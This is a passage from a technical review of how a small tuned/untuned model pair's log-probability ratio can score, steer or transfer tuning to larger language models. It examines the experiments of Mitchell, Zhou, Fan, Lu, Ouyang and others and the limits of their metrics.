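Adding a pair's full log-ratio to its own reference model gives back the tuned model exactly. For the pair with the best ranking results, this would lower the reference model's accuracy from 45.2% to 25.8%. This drop doesn't show up in best-of-N selection because a competent generator has already written all the candidates. During generation, the log-ratio also raises the probability of text that no candidate in a ranking test would contain.

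### Supervising every prefix

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training only on whole responses leaves the step scores poorly determined, because many ways of dividing a response's total score among its tokens fit the same final label. Correct totals for every possible response would determine the step scores, but training covers only a few responses to each prompt.

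The alternative keeps the log-ratio but trains it on prefixes. At each token, it divides the running total of the log-ratio by the number of tokens so far, applies a sigmoid, and trains the result to predict whether the finished response was correct. Each prefix therefore gets the label of its full response, so a correct step can get a bad label, but over many samples the labels reflect how often responses succeed from that point.

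Gao and colleagues compared this method with Yuan and colleagues' method on four base models. They measured best-of-N accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and step scoring on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a written solution. ProcessBench's F1 score, out of 100, balances accuracy on solutions with an error against accuracy on solutions without one.

| Base model | Best-of-N, trained on responses | Best-of-N, trained on prefixes | F1, trained on responses | F1, trained on prefixes | F1, explicit reward model |
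|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

On three of the four models, the two log-ratios chose whole responses almost equally well, yet their step scores differed by 3 to 8 points. The largest difference was almost 14 points, on Qwen3 0.6B. A log-ratio can therefore do well at ranking whole responses even if its values within them are unreliable, and token-by-token addition uses those values. Text format may explain part of the difference, because the best-of-N candidates came from the same supervised model as the training data, while ProcessBench solutions are laid out differently.

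The value of a prefix is easier to learn than the credit for a single token. Gao and colleagues cut off solutions by Qwen3 0.6B at random points, tried each of the five most likely next tokens, and completed the solution once from each. Across the 2,500 continuations, the running total of the log-ratio predicted success moderately well, but the change in the total from the one new token had a correlation of only 0.023 with success, about one standard error from zero.

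A single completion is a noisy measure, however. If the choice of token typically moved the chance of success by 5 percentage points, even a perfect token score would have a correlation of only about 0.11 with the outcome. The result does not support the token scores, but it is only weak evidence against them.

Token scores still helped as training rewards in three of four comparisons. Qwen3 0.6B averaged 14.5% on five mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning on final answers alone. Adding token rewards from a DPO log-ratio gave 14.0%, and adding them from the log-ratio trained on prefixes gave 16.3%. For Qwen3 8B, the corresponding averages were 33.5%, 34.3% and 36.3%.

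### One model with and without a hint

Nguyen and colleagues tested a log-ratio that compares one model under two prompts, so it measures the effect of a hint rather than the effect of tuning. They used the AUC to summarize how well such scores separate correct responses from incorrect ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If two correct responses score 3 and 1 and two incorrect ones score 2 and 0, the correct response scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

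On AIME 2025, where the score compared a helpful hint with a misleading one, adjusting for response length lowered the AUC from 0.505 to 0.474, meaning wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than correct ones. A separate judge model with the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the hints did contain useful information.

The hints for AIME came from a model that had read the solution, so a solution could score high just because the hint described it. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues scored solutions with hints written for other attempts at the same problem. The AUC fell from 0.588 to 0.512 with one kind of hint and to 0.416 with another.

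The much higher AUCs on biology questions are not directly comparable with the AIME result. The biology hint was the correct answer, and the score compared the model with that hint to the model without it. The AIME score was also centred by subtracting the average score over possible next tokens at each position. With centring, the biology AUCs drop from 0.924 to 0.751 with reasoning mode off and from 0.813 to 0.626 with it on. Within a single question, the uncentred AUCs are 0.833 and 0.709 respectively, well above chance.

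On AIME, Nguyen and colleagues also scored responses by the log-ratio between the model with a helpful hint and the model without one. The average score per token was negative for both correct (−0.033) and incorrect (−0.050) responses. The unhinted model had written the responses, and the average log-ratio over text sampled from the model in the denominator is minus a KL divergence, which cannot be positive. Likewise, responses from a reference model have a negative average log-ratio whatever the reward, while responses from the tuned model have a positive one. A ranking test that takes its good responses from one model and its bad ones from the other may therefore measure which model wrote the text rather than how good it is.

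### When a ratio tracks action value

Nguyen and colleagues note that such a ratio ranks next tokens correctly if one distribution describes the tokens in successful solutions and the other describes those in failed ones. By Bayes' rule, the log-ratio for a token is then the log-odds of success after the token minus the log-odds before it. In the earlier shirt problem, the division sign raises the chance of success from 20% to 80%, so its log-ratio would be 2.77. However, nothing guarantees that a model given a helpful hint and a model given a misleading one produce these two distributions, respectively.

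Correct ranking is also not enough for training. To value every small shift of probability between next tokens in proportion to its effect on the outcome, a score $d(s,v)$ must satisfy

$$d(s,v) = \omega_0(s) + \omega_1(s)\, Q(s,v), \qquad \omega_1(s) > 0$$

for every token $v$. Here $Q(s,v)$ is the expected reward after the token if the model continues as usual, and $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ may depend on the prefix but not on the token. This is the affine condition. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate it with three tokens whose action values are 0, 1 and 2 and whose scores are 0, 1 and 4. The ranking is perfect. Yet if we take a probability of 0.2 from the middle token and give half to each of the others, the expected reward stays the same while the expected score rises by 0.2. Training on this score would push the model toward a change that achieves nothing.

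The log-ratio of an exactly tuned model meets the affine condition for the soft action value, with a scale of $1/\beta$, but generally not for the expected reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, tokens after which the reference model succeeds 20%, 50% and 80% of the time have soft action values of 0.412, 0.717 and 0.905. These are in the same order as the success rates, but the gap between the first two is about 1.6 times the gap between the last two. This uneven spacing is correct for KL-regularized tuning, so a log-ratio that contains no error can still score badly on spacing in a test against plain success rates.

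### Ranking and transfer

Yuan and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter scorer improved the selection of answers from a 70-billion-parameter generator, so a small model's scores can help to choose among a larger model's responses. This does not show that the implied reward transfers across sizes. For the reward to transfer, the larger model, given the same tuning, would need log-ratios that match the small pair's up to a constant for each prompt. The experiment did not test this because it did not include a tuned 70-billion-parameter model.

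Two log-ratios can rank every response identically but imply different changes to the large model's probabilities. Suppose a correct answer's log-ratio is 2 higher than a wrong answer's in the small pair, and tuning the large model would produce a gap of 0.5. Both log-ratios have an AUC of 1. Reweighting the large model's responses by the small pair's log-ratio multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 7.4, while tuning would multiply them by 1.6.

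Failure at ranking does not rule out transfer either. If a bug flipped every preference label, a small and a large model could both learn the same reversed reward. The small models' log-ratio would then rank every pair of responses wrongly, but reweighting the untuned large model's responses by that log-ratio would exactly reproduce the large model tuned on the flipped labels.

These ranking tests also cover only tuned models that learned from labelled responses through DPO or a similar loss, which trains the log-ratio directly as a scorer. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model to increase the reward given by a separate scorer, and the log-ratio is a by-product. The ranking accuracy and sensitivity to wording of DPO pairs may therefore not carry over to pairs tuned with reinforcement learning.

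## Decoding experiments that apply a small pair's ratio to a larger model

Most decoding experiments add a small pair's log-ratio to a larger untuned model and compare benchmark scores. A higher score is weak evidence that the log-ratio carries the right reward, because almost any push toward answering the question, writing out the steps or stopping on time improves an untuned model. The theory makes the stronger prediction that, if the two sizes share a reward and beta, and local-normalization error is small, the steered model at strength 1 should give every response the same probability as the large model tuned directly. Testing this requires a directly tuned large model.

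### Emulated fine-tuning in both directions

Mitchell and colleagues called their method emulated fine-tuning and tested it on three model families: Llama 1 (7 and 65 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion) and Falcon (7 and 180 billion). In each family they compared the small tuned model, the large tuned model, the large untuned model plus the small pair's log-ratio, and the small untuned model plus the large pair's log-ratio. The models answered 256 everyday prompts and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in the answers and estimated the chance that a very critical user would be fully satisfied.

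The scores were rescaled so that the small tuned model gets 0 and the large tuned model gets 1. Llama 1 had no tuned 65-billion-parameter version, so a tuned 33-billion-parameter model was used instead. A score of 1 in that family therefore does not mean that steering the 65-billion-parameter model matched the effect of tuning it.

If both sizes share a reward and nothing else goes wrong, adding the small pair's log-ratio to the large untuned model should give the large tuned model, which scores 1 on everything. Adding the large pair's log-ratio to the small untuned model should give the small tuned model, which scores 0. The steered large models achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factuality on average and a smaller share of the gain in helpfulness. The steered small models were predicted not to improve, but they did, mostly in helpfulness.

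One explanation is that tuning the large model implied a better reward. Another is that token-by-token addition gave the small model the large pair's action values, which predict the reward when a more competent model finishes the answer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it does rule out the possibility that both pairs share the same reward and addition transfers it without error.

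The steered large model also chose the same tokens as the small tuned model most of the time. Mitchell and colleagues used this to speed up generation by having the small tuned model propose blocks of eight tokens for the other models to check, which raised the speed from 6.0 to 13.8 tokens per second without changing the output. The steered model and the small tuned model differed sharply on a few tokens, such as the number of calories in a cup of cauliflower. This fits the large gain in factuality, since correcting a few facts can remove most of the errors in an answer.

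They also tried to limit off-distribution error by ignoring the difference between the large and small untuned models for tokens outside the small tuned model's most probable choices. Errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289 with a cutoff at 95% of the probability, but rose to 0.352 with a cutoff at 90%. If the test used 256 prompts, the standard error of each figure would be about 0.03, so the fall is well within the noise and the rise is barely outside it. A rise would make sense, though, if some of the large model's correct facts were tokens to which the small model gave low probability.

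### Choosing among the large model's own responses

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the small pair's log-ratio only to choose among texts that the large model generates, without changing the large model's probabilities. The search keeps $W$ partial responses. For each one, the large model samples $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens, the small pair scores all $WK$ results by their total log-ratio so far, and the search keeps the best $W$. Once every response is finished, the search returns the one with the highest total. With $W = 1$ and no limit on $L$, this is best-of-N selection. The small models don't need to share the large model's vocabulary, and the search doesn't need access to the large model's probabilities.

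The search mainly reduces local-normalization error. Best-of-N selection scores whole responses, so it never divides by the per-token sums that cause the error. With short chunks, part of the error returns, because the running total measures how well the small model would finish a partial response. The search may then drop an opening that only the large model can complete. Sampling from the large model also stops an extreme log-ratio from promoting a token to which the large model gives almost no probability. But the small pair can still wrongly score a good response that the large model writes and the small models never would. The search also doesn't correct a reward mismatch.

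Like the ranking tests, selection ignores the scale of the reward, so a successful search does not show that the small pair's log-ratios match those that tuning the large model would produce. Choosing the best of $N$ samples makes a response at most $N$ times as likely, however high its log-ratio.

Zhou and colleagues' most controlled test used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They tuned it with DPO on preferences generated from a known reward, once for positive film reviews and once for summaries of Reddit posts. They then used the small pair's ratio to steer pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters, and tuned the same models directly for comparison. On summaries, steering nearly matched direct tuning.

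On film reviews, the best method was token-by-token addition with a strength of 4, the highest of the five strengths tested. Emulating the same tuning should need a strength of 1. But the evaluation measured only the known reward, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model, so stronger steering could keep raising the score even after the model had moved further than tuning would have taken it. Measuring the KL-regularized objective would have shown whether a strength of 1 was best.

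The harder test used two existing pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, each before and after DPO. The table shows the percentage of the 805 AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts on which each model's answer beat GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge. The small pairs' log-probability ratios could not be added to Llama 3's log-probabilities because its vocabulary differs from theirs.

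| Large model | Small pair | Alone | Addition, best strength | Best of 4 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Zephyr | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Tulu 2 | 16.2 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Zephyr | 34.4 | – | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Tulu 2 | 34.4 | – | 36.0 | 39.1 |

The gains are surprising because the tuned small models were much weaker than the large ones, with win rates of 13.2% for Zephyr and 9.5% for Tulu 2. However, a win rate near 35% on 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points. With either pair, the search also raised the win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which outsiders can use only through an API, from 16.0% to about 20%.

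This test provides little evidence about emulating the tuning of a large model, because the large models' developers had already instruction-tuned them. Zhou and colleagues also did not compare the search with direct tuning of the large models, because they thought it nearly impossible to reproduce the small pairs' exact training. The large models' gains did not match the small pairs' own improvements either. DPO raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.7 points and Tulu's by only 0.4, yet the Tulu pair helped Llama 3 more. The log-ratio evidently favors answers that the judge also prefers, but this could reflect a general preference for better chat answers.

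### Changing the strength at every step

Fan and colleagues kept token-by-token addition but chose a new strength between 0 and 2 for each token, so that the large model's next-token distribution moved about as far as the small model's had. They steered Llama 2 13B on five tasks, using a separate pair of 1.1-billion- or 7-billion-parameter models for each task, and compared the results with a 13-billion-parameter model tuned for each task. The table shows three of the tasks and the average over all five. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and MMLU and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests.

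| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, untuned | 6.9 | 46.1 | 51.3 | 29.9 |
| 1.1B, tuned | 12.5 | 29.0 | 37.3 | 25.3 |
| 13B with 1.1B pair, strength 1 | 16.9 | 31.5 | 39.9 | 30.0 |
| 13B with 1.1B pair, changing strength | 18.3 | 37.1 | 48.3 | 34.4 |
| 7B, tuned | 37.1 | 60.0 | 56.2 | 44.1 |
| 13B with 7B pair, strength 1 | 37.7 | 61.0 | 56.2 | 44.4 |
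| 13B with 7B pair, changing strength | 39.3 | 61.6 | 57.2 | 46.1 |
| 13B, tuned | 47.2 | 61.9 | 57.9 | 47.8 |

(The paper's own averages for the 1.1B pair, 31.7 and 34.9, are slightly higher than the five task scores give.)

Fan and colleagues report that the 7B pair closed 96.4% of the gap to direct tuning. That figure is the steered 13B model's average score, 46.1, divided by the directly tuned 13B model's, 47.8. By the same measure, the tuned 7B model alone closes 92%. Measured from the untuned 13B model's score, steering with a changing strength closes about 90% of the gap, and the tuned 7B model closes 80%. The tuned 13B model averages 3.7 points more than the tuned 7B model. Adding the 7B pair's ratio at a fixed strength of 1 captures 8% of that difference, and using a changing strength captures 54%.

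The 1.1B pair, applied at a fixed strength, lowered the 13B model's score by 11 points on MMLU and 15 on TruthfulQA. If the answers are single letters, local-normalization error cannot explain the loss, so the log-ratio itself must have been wrong for the larger model. The untuned 1.1B model scores 25% on MMLU, no better than chance, so on many questions the pair's log-ratio probably reflects a guess and can override a correct answer from the larger model.

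A changing strength is consistent with one reward at a fixed scale. In the earlier example with two-token responses, both models had the same reward and beta. Exact tuning raises the odds of a first A by a factor of 2.5 in the small model and 3.7 in the large one, so when the small pair's log-ratio is added to the large model, the strength must be 1.43 at the first token to match exact tuning. At the second token, the right strength is 1. The best strength changes from step to step because the large model finishes its responses differently from the small one.

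Fan and colleagues' rule does not produce these values. At the first token the two untuned models agree exactly, so the rule sets the strength to 1, and after an A it raises it to 2. A single strength per step also cannot correct a log-ratio that has the wrong sign for one token and the right sign for another. In their experiments, the rule beat fixed strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, whose quality varied a lot from task to task. This supports the claim that no single strength is right everywhere, but it does not show whether the cause is local-normalization error or a reward that differs between model sizes.

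### Training a network to hold the change

Using a small pair's ratio requires running two small models at each decoding step. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning*, replaced the pair with one network that outputs the change in logits directly. During training, they added its output to the logits of a frozen small model and minimized the usual supervised loss on demonstrations. After training, they added the same network's output to the logits of larger models.

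At the optimum, the network's output for each next token equals the log of the demonstrators' probability minus the log of the frozen model's probability, plus a constant. This is the log-ratio that supervised tuning produces, and it can differ between model sizes even if training works perfectly.

Lu and colleagues could check this because they also tuned Llama 2 models of every size on the same 86,000 dialogues. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark in which GPT-4 grades responses out of 10. The 1.1B model is TinyLlama.

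| Model | Tuned directly | With 1.1B network | With 7B network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 3.84 | 3.62 | – |
| 7B | 5.93 | 4.62 | 5.96 |
| 13B | 6.23 | 4.74 | 6.34 |
| 70B | 7.08 | 4.92 | 6.56 |

The 7B network matches direct tuning on the 13B model but trails it by half a point on the 70B model. The 1.1B network trails by 0.2 points on the model it was trained with, 1.3 on the 7B model and 2.2 on the 70B model. The shortfall should not grow with model size if tuning caused the same shift at every size, as the RAST method assumes. On GSM8K, the 70B model solved 35.6% of the problems when tuned directly, 27.9% with the 7B network and 12.4% with the 1.1B network.

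Penalizing large logit changes during training improved the transfer. With the penalty, the 1.1B network raised the 70B model's GSM8K score from 12.4% to 24.9% and its score on ARC science questions from 52.6% to 62.8%, almost equal to direct tuning. The same network did slightly worse at chat on the 1.1B model it had trained with. Part of the unpenalized change therefore seems to have corrected faults in the small model that the larger model did not have. The penalty also increased toxic outputs from the 70B model from 42% to 70% on one test.

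Lu and colleagues also tested how much of the change is only style by replacing the network with a single small layer on top of a pretrained model. The resulting model wrote like an assistant but could not apply its knowledge to solve problems, and it scored more than 3 points lower on MT-Bench than a fully tuned model. A general shift toward assistant-like text therefore does not explain everything the larger networks learned.

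A 1.1B network trained on millions of mathematics and code examples did better. With it, the 70B model solved 44.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 35.6% for the directly tuned model. But the directly tuned model was trained on the chat dialogues, not the mathematics data, so the comparison shows the value of the data rather than how completely the tuning transferred.

### Tasks with only one output

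*Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same training formula and described the added network as an explicit reward model. Its image experiments are the cleanest tests in this group because the model chooses a single label for each picture. It makes no later choices, so local-normalization error is zero and any remaining gap must come from reward mismatch or off-distribution error.

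Researchers tuned an explicit reward on one pretrained image model, then applied it to others that were larger or had trained on better data, and compared the results with directly tuned versions of those models. The explicit reward was about as accurate as a small pair's log-ratio, and it benefited from the better target models. It was also faster. With a 7B reward, Llama 2 13B took 27.8 milliseconds to generate each token, compared with 39.8 with a small pair and 26.0 for the 13B model alone.

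Accuracy can miss errors in the transferred reward, though. Suppose tuning raises the small model's probability for the correct label from 20% to 80%, which multiplies the odds by 16. Applying the same reward to a larger untuned model that gives the label 60% would raise that probability to 96%. If direct tuning would raise it only to 90%, the correct factor was 6. Both versions of the larger model choose the correct label, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal the error.

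Their theorem on replacing the pretrained model has a similar gap. If the old and new models are close, the two steered models are also close, but the main reason to switch to a larger model is that its predictions are different. The theorem also does not compare the steered new model with a directly tuned one.

The reward can also fail when instruction tuning barely improves the small model, as happened with Falcon 3 1B on code. Adding that model's reward to the 7B and 10B models lowered their scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, below those of the untuned models.

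### A small pair from another family

Hayase and colleagues tested their byte-level method by steering Llama 3.1 8B with the small OLMo 2 pair. On GSM8K, the untuned Llama solved 55.3% of problems, the small tuned OLMo 51.9%, and the steered Llama 76.6%. On MMLU, the scores were 27.8%, 35.2% and 59.5%, in the same order.

The steered model beat both of its components by more than 20 points on each test, so it is not just an average of them. The untuned Llama had no examples in its MMLU prompt and scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The small pair can't have supplied the missing knowledge, because its tuned model scored only 35.2%. More likely, Llama's weights already contained many of the answers, and the small pair made it reason and reply in the expected form. The comparison did not include a Llama 8B tuned with the OLMo recipe, so it cannot show whether the small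 pair shifted Llama's outputs by the right amount.

Working in bytes also gives local-normalization error more chances to arise. By the paper's conversion, a token of English text is about 4.5 characters long, so a 500-token response involves more than 2,000 normalizations instead of 500. The method still worked well, which suggests that the error matters little when most of the gain comes from format.

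### Telling a reward from a useful nudge

The experiments differ in whether they could have detected a wrong reward.

| Experiment | Large model tuned the same way for comparison | Local-normalization error | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Yes, but smaller than the steered model in Llama 1 | Possible | GPT-4's judgement |
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-2 pair | Yes | Reduced by the search | Known reward |
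| Zhou and colleagues, 7B pairs | No | Reduced by the search | Win rate |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | Possible, except on one-letter answers | Task scores |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | Possible | Task scores |
| Chijiwa and colleagues, images | Yes | None | Accuracy |
| Hayase and colleagues | No | Possible at every byte | Task scores |

The GPT-2 experiment comes closest to a direct test, because the true reward is known and the larger models had the same tuning. The image experiments eliminate one of the three errors. But all these experiments compare scores, and two models with the same score can give very different probabilities to the same response.

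Steering the large model with a pair tuned for a different task would test whether the log-ratio's benefit is specific to the task the pair was tuned for. Fan and colleagues ran a similar test, steering the 13B model with four 7B pairs, none of them tuned for MMLU, and letting the method choose one pair at each step. The model scored 51.3% on MMLU, the same as without steering, whereas the pair tuned for MMLU had raised it to 57.2%. The gain therefore depended on using a pair tuned for MMLU. This evidence is limited because the method can set the steering strength close to zero, which avoids both harm and benefit.

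Tuning the small model on preferences with flipped labels would be a stricter test of the theory. If the theory is right, steering with the resulting log-ratio should make the large model worse by as much as tuning it directly on the same labels. This would not happen if the log-ratio helped only by making an untuned model behave like an assistant.

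## Measurements of the same shift at different model sizes

Researchers can tune models of several sizes with one recipe and measure how each model's probabilities change on the same text. Ouyang and colleagues did this to test their hypothesis that the changes from reinforcement learning hardly depend on model size. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to their tuned versions from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open collection of models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They also steered the larger untuned models by adding the changes from the smaller pairs at each token, a method they call RAST.

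### How often the untuned model would pick the same token

Path coverage is the share of tokens in a tuned model's solution that the untuned model also ranks first when given the preceding tokens. On 50 solutions to problems from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark, coverage was 96.03% for the 7B model, 95.60% for the 14B and 95.22% for the 32B.

These figures show that tuning changes few top choices. They do not show that it makes the same changes at every size, because path coverage does not compare the changes across sizes. Ouyang and colleagues name only the tuned 32B model as the source of the solutions. If all three untuned models were given those solutions, the untuned 7B predicted them slightly better than the untuned 32B did, even though tuning had started from the 32B. Coverage would then mostly measure how predictable the text is.

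Much of a mathematical solution, such as an expression copied from the line above, is easy to predict. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) compares an untuned 0.6B Qwen3 model with an 8B Qwen3 reasoning model. Although the models differ in both size and training, their predictions diverge strongly at only a few positions.

The few disagreements also account for most of the benefit of tuning. The tuned 32B model's MATH500 solutions average 659 tokens, so a coverage of 95.22% leaves about 32 disagreements per solution. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found that tuning changed the top choice at 1.0–4.1% of positions in four model pairs with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Using the tuned model's token at each of these positions reproduced its accuracy exactly. This was guaranteed, because they always chose the most probable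 token, so following the tuned model wherever the two disagree produces the tuned model's own text. In a more informative control, random alternatives at the same positions gave no improvement.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a stricter version. They sampled from an untuned Qwen3 4B model and used the tuned model's token only where the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. These substitutions raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%. The tuned model reached 19.3%, so the substituted tokens accounted for nearly all the gain.

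Ouyang and colleagues also found that a steered 32B model had a coverage of 96.37%. A perfect copy of the tuned model would reach 100%. Steering removed only about a quarter of the disagreements, though some of the remaining ones may be harmless, such as "So" in place of "Thus".

### Comparing the directions of logit changes

Cosine similarity can compare the changes that tuning makes at different model sizes. At each position, subtracting the untuned model's logits from the tuned model's gives a list with one number per vocabulary token. The cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Ouyang and colleagues computed it on 50 solutions by the tuned 32B model and averaged over positions. Pairs of sizes with more similar changes also had higher recovery rates, meaning that steering recovered more of the gain from direct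 tuning. This correlation is based on only six pairs, since there were four sizes.

Cosine similarity does not measure magnitude. Suppose tuning changes three tokens' logits by 1, 0 and −1 in a small model and by 3, 0 and −3 in a large one. The similarity between the two shifts is 1, but tuning multiplies the odds of the first token against the third by 7.4 in the small model and by 403 in the large one.

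The arbitrary constant in raw logits can also make opposite changes look alike. Suppose one model's logits change by 1, 0 and −1 and another's by −1, 0 and 1, so the cosine similarity between the changes is −1. Adding 10 to every logit of both tuned models leaves their probabilities the same, but the changes become 11, 10 and 9 in one model and 9, 10 and 11 in the other, and the similarity becomes 0.987. Subtracting the average from each model's changes before computing the similarity would remove this problem.

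The measure also weights every token in the vocabulary equally, though only a handful could plausibly come next. Averaging over positions likewise counts a copied expression as much as the decision to check a result. The tuned 32B model wrote all the text, so the similarity might be different on solutions written by a smaller model.

### Recovery rates

The recovery rate is the steered model's gain over the untuned large model, divided by the directly tuned model's gain. On MATH500, the untuned 32B model scored 68.6%, the same model steered by the 14B pair scored 80.7%, and the tuned 32B model scored 81.3%. The recovery rate is 12.1/12.7, or 95.3%.

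The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The first four numeric columns are accuracies in percent, and the last is the average of the six recovery rates.

| Large model | Small pair | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Large, steered | Large, tuned | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 14B | 45.3 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 58.8 | 84.8% |
| 32B | 7B | 45.3 | 50.9 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 63.4% |
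| 32B | 1.5B | 45.3 | – | 49.3 | 58.8 | 27.0% |
| 14B | 7B | 43.3 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 83.9% |
| 14B | 1.5B | 43.3 | – | 47.1 | 53.5 | 37.0% |
| 7B | 1.5B | 39.6 | – | 44.5 | 50.9 | 45.0% |

(Ouyang and colleagues print a recovery rate of 84.1% for the 1.5B pair with the 32B model on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems. Their accuracies give 32.5%, which the average here uses.)

The 7B pair recovers 63% of the gain when steering the 32B model, while the 14B pair recovers 85%. If the shift were the same at every size, the two pairs should do equally well. Reward mismatch could cause the gap, but so could a larger local-normalization error.

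The 1.5B pair does much worse, but according to a note to the results, the prompt in these runs did not match the one used to train the small tuned model. An appendix instead describes a simpler prompt that follows the 1.5B model's training. The mismatch affects all three rows for the 1.5B pair, so it does not readily explain why recovery falls from 45% to 37% to 27% as the large model grows.

The small tuned model already outperforms the large untuned one in every row where its score is available, so part of each recovery rate can be achieved without steering. Steering the 32B model with the 14B pair closes 51% of the accuracy gap between the tuned 14B and tuned 32B models. The 7B pair closes 35% of the corresponding gap when steering the 32B model and 42% when steering the 14B model.

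Ouyang and colleagues also scored the untuned models differently. They ran these models once with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but averaged 32 sampled runs for all the others. Sampling usually lowers an untuned model's accuracy. If the untuned 32B model had scored 60% on MATH500 with sampling, the 7B pair's recovery rate there would have been 89% instead of 82%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the untuned 32B model solved one and the untuned 14B model solved two, so a single problem can change the recovery rate a lot.

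High accuracy at a steering strength of 1 is also only weak evidence that the small pair's log-ratios are the right size for the large model. On MATH500, steering worked well at every strength from about 0.3 to 1.5, and best at 0.5.

Other measurements show that the steered and tuned models behave differently. The 32B model steered by the 14B pair wrote solutions 2–11% shorter than the tuned 32B model's on all six benchmarks. It also solved at least as many problems as the tuned model when given several attempts at each, which suggests that its solutions were more varied. Greater variety is useful, but exact emulation would have reproduced the tuned model's lower variety.

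Ouyang and colleagues also steered the 32B model with the 14B, 7B and 1.5B pairs combined. Accuracy on MATH500 was about 75.6%, compared with 80.7% for the 14B pair alone. They suspect the combination didn't help because the three shifts are so similar. But averaging three identical shifts would give the same accuracy as using one, so the drop suggests that the shifts differ or that the combined strength was too high.

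### Llama and code

Ouyang and colleagues steered an untuned Llama 3.1 70B model with an 8B pair from SimpleRL-Zoo. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K, from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH500, and by 1.2 to 4.4 points on the other four benchmarks. They suggest that the gains were larger on GSM8K and MATH500 because the small model was trained on problems from the same two sources. There was no tuned 70B model for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect of direct tuning the 8B pair reproduced.

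The test on code also did not include a tuned version of the larger model. A 7B pair tuned on programming problems raised a 14B Qwen2.5 model's average on three benchmarks from 62.1% to 66.5%.

### Supervised tuning on the same data

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-model Control*, compared the effects of supervised tuning on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, using the same 52,000 instructions with answers by GPT-4. They measured each model's change in log-probabilities, which avoids the arbitrary constant in raw logits. On one question, about the cause of the northern lights, heat maps of the changes looked very similar across models.

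They also compared the changes on 50 prompts using the Sinkhorn divergence, which measures how far the points in one set must move to match another set. Lower values mean more similar changes. As a control, they tuned one of the two models on GSM8K instead.

| Models | Both tuned on the instructions | One tuned on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 7B | 0.658 | 3.522 |
| Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B | 1.046 | 4.760 |
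| Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B | 0.754 | 3.382 |

Changing the training data made the shifts 4.5 to 5.4 times as far apart, so the shift depends strongly on that data. This is a fairly easy test, because answers to general instructions and solutions to arithmetic problems differ a lot in style. Wu and colleagues did not compare two runs of the same model, which would have shown how small the divergence can get. The measure does not match tokens by name, so it can handle different vocabularies, and a low value doesn't strictly require that tuning favoured the same words.

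To use this similarity, Wu and colleagues trained a network with 110 million parameters to adjust the logits of a frozen Llama 2 7B, much as Lu and colleagues did with larger networks. Wu's group then added the network's output to that of other models. The table shows the percentage of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts on which each model's answer beat that of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Untuned | With the network | Tuned directly |
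|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.2 | 30.4 | 68.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.3 | 39.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.6 | 49.8 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 33.3 | 79.9 |

The network achieved 41% of the gain from direct tuning on the 7B model it was trained with and 48% on the 13B model. In this case, moving to a larger model did not reduce the share of the gain, and the main limit was probably the size of the network. But adding the log-ratio of a tuned and an untuned 110-million-parameter model lowered the 70B model's win rate from 11.6% to 8.6%. Lu and colleagues' networks had also transferred less well to larger models, so the results for supervised tuning show no consistent effect of model size.

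### How the starting model shapes the shift

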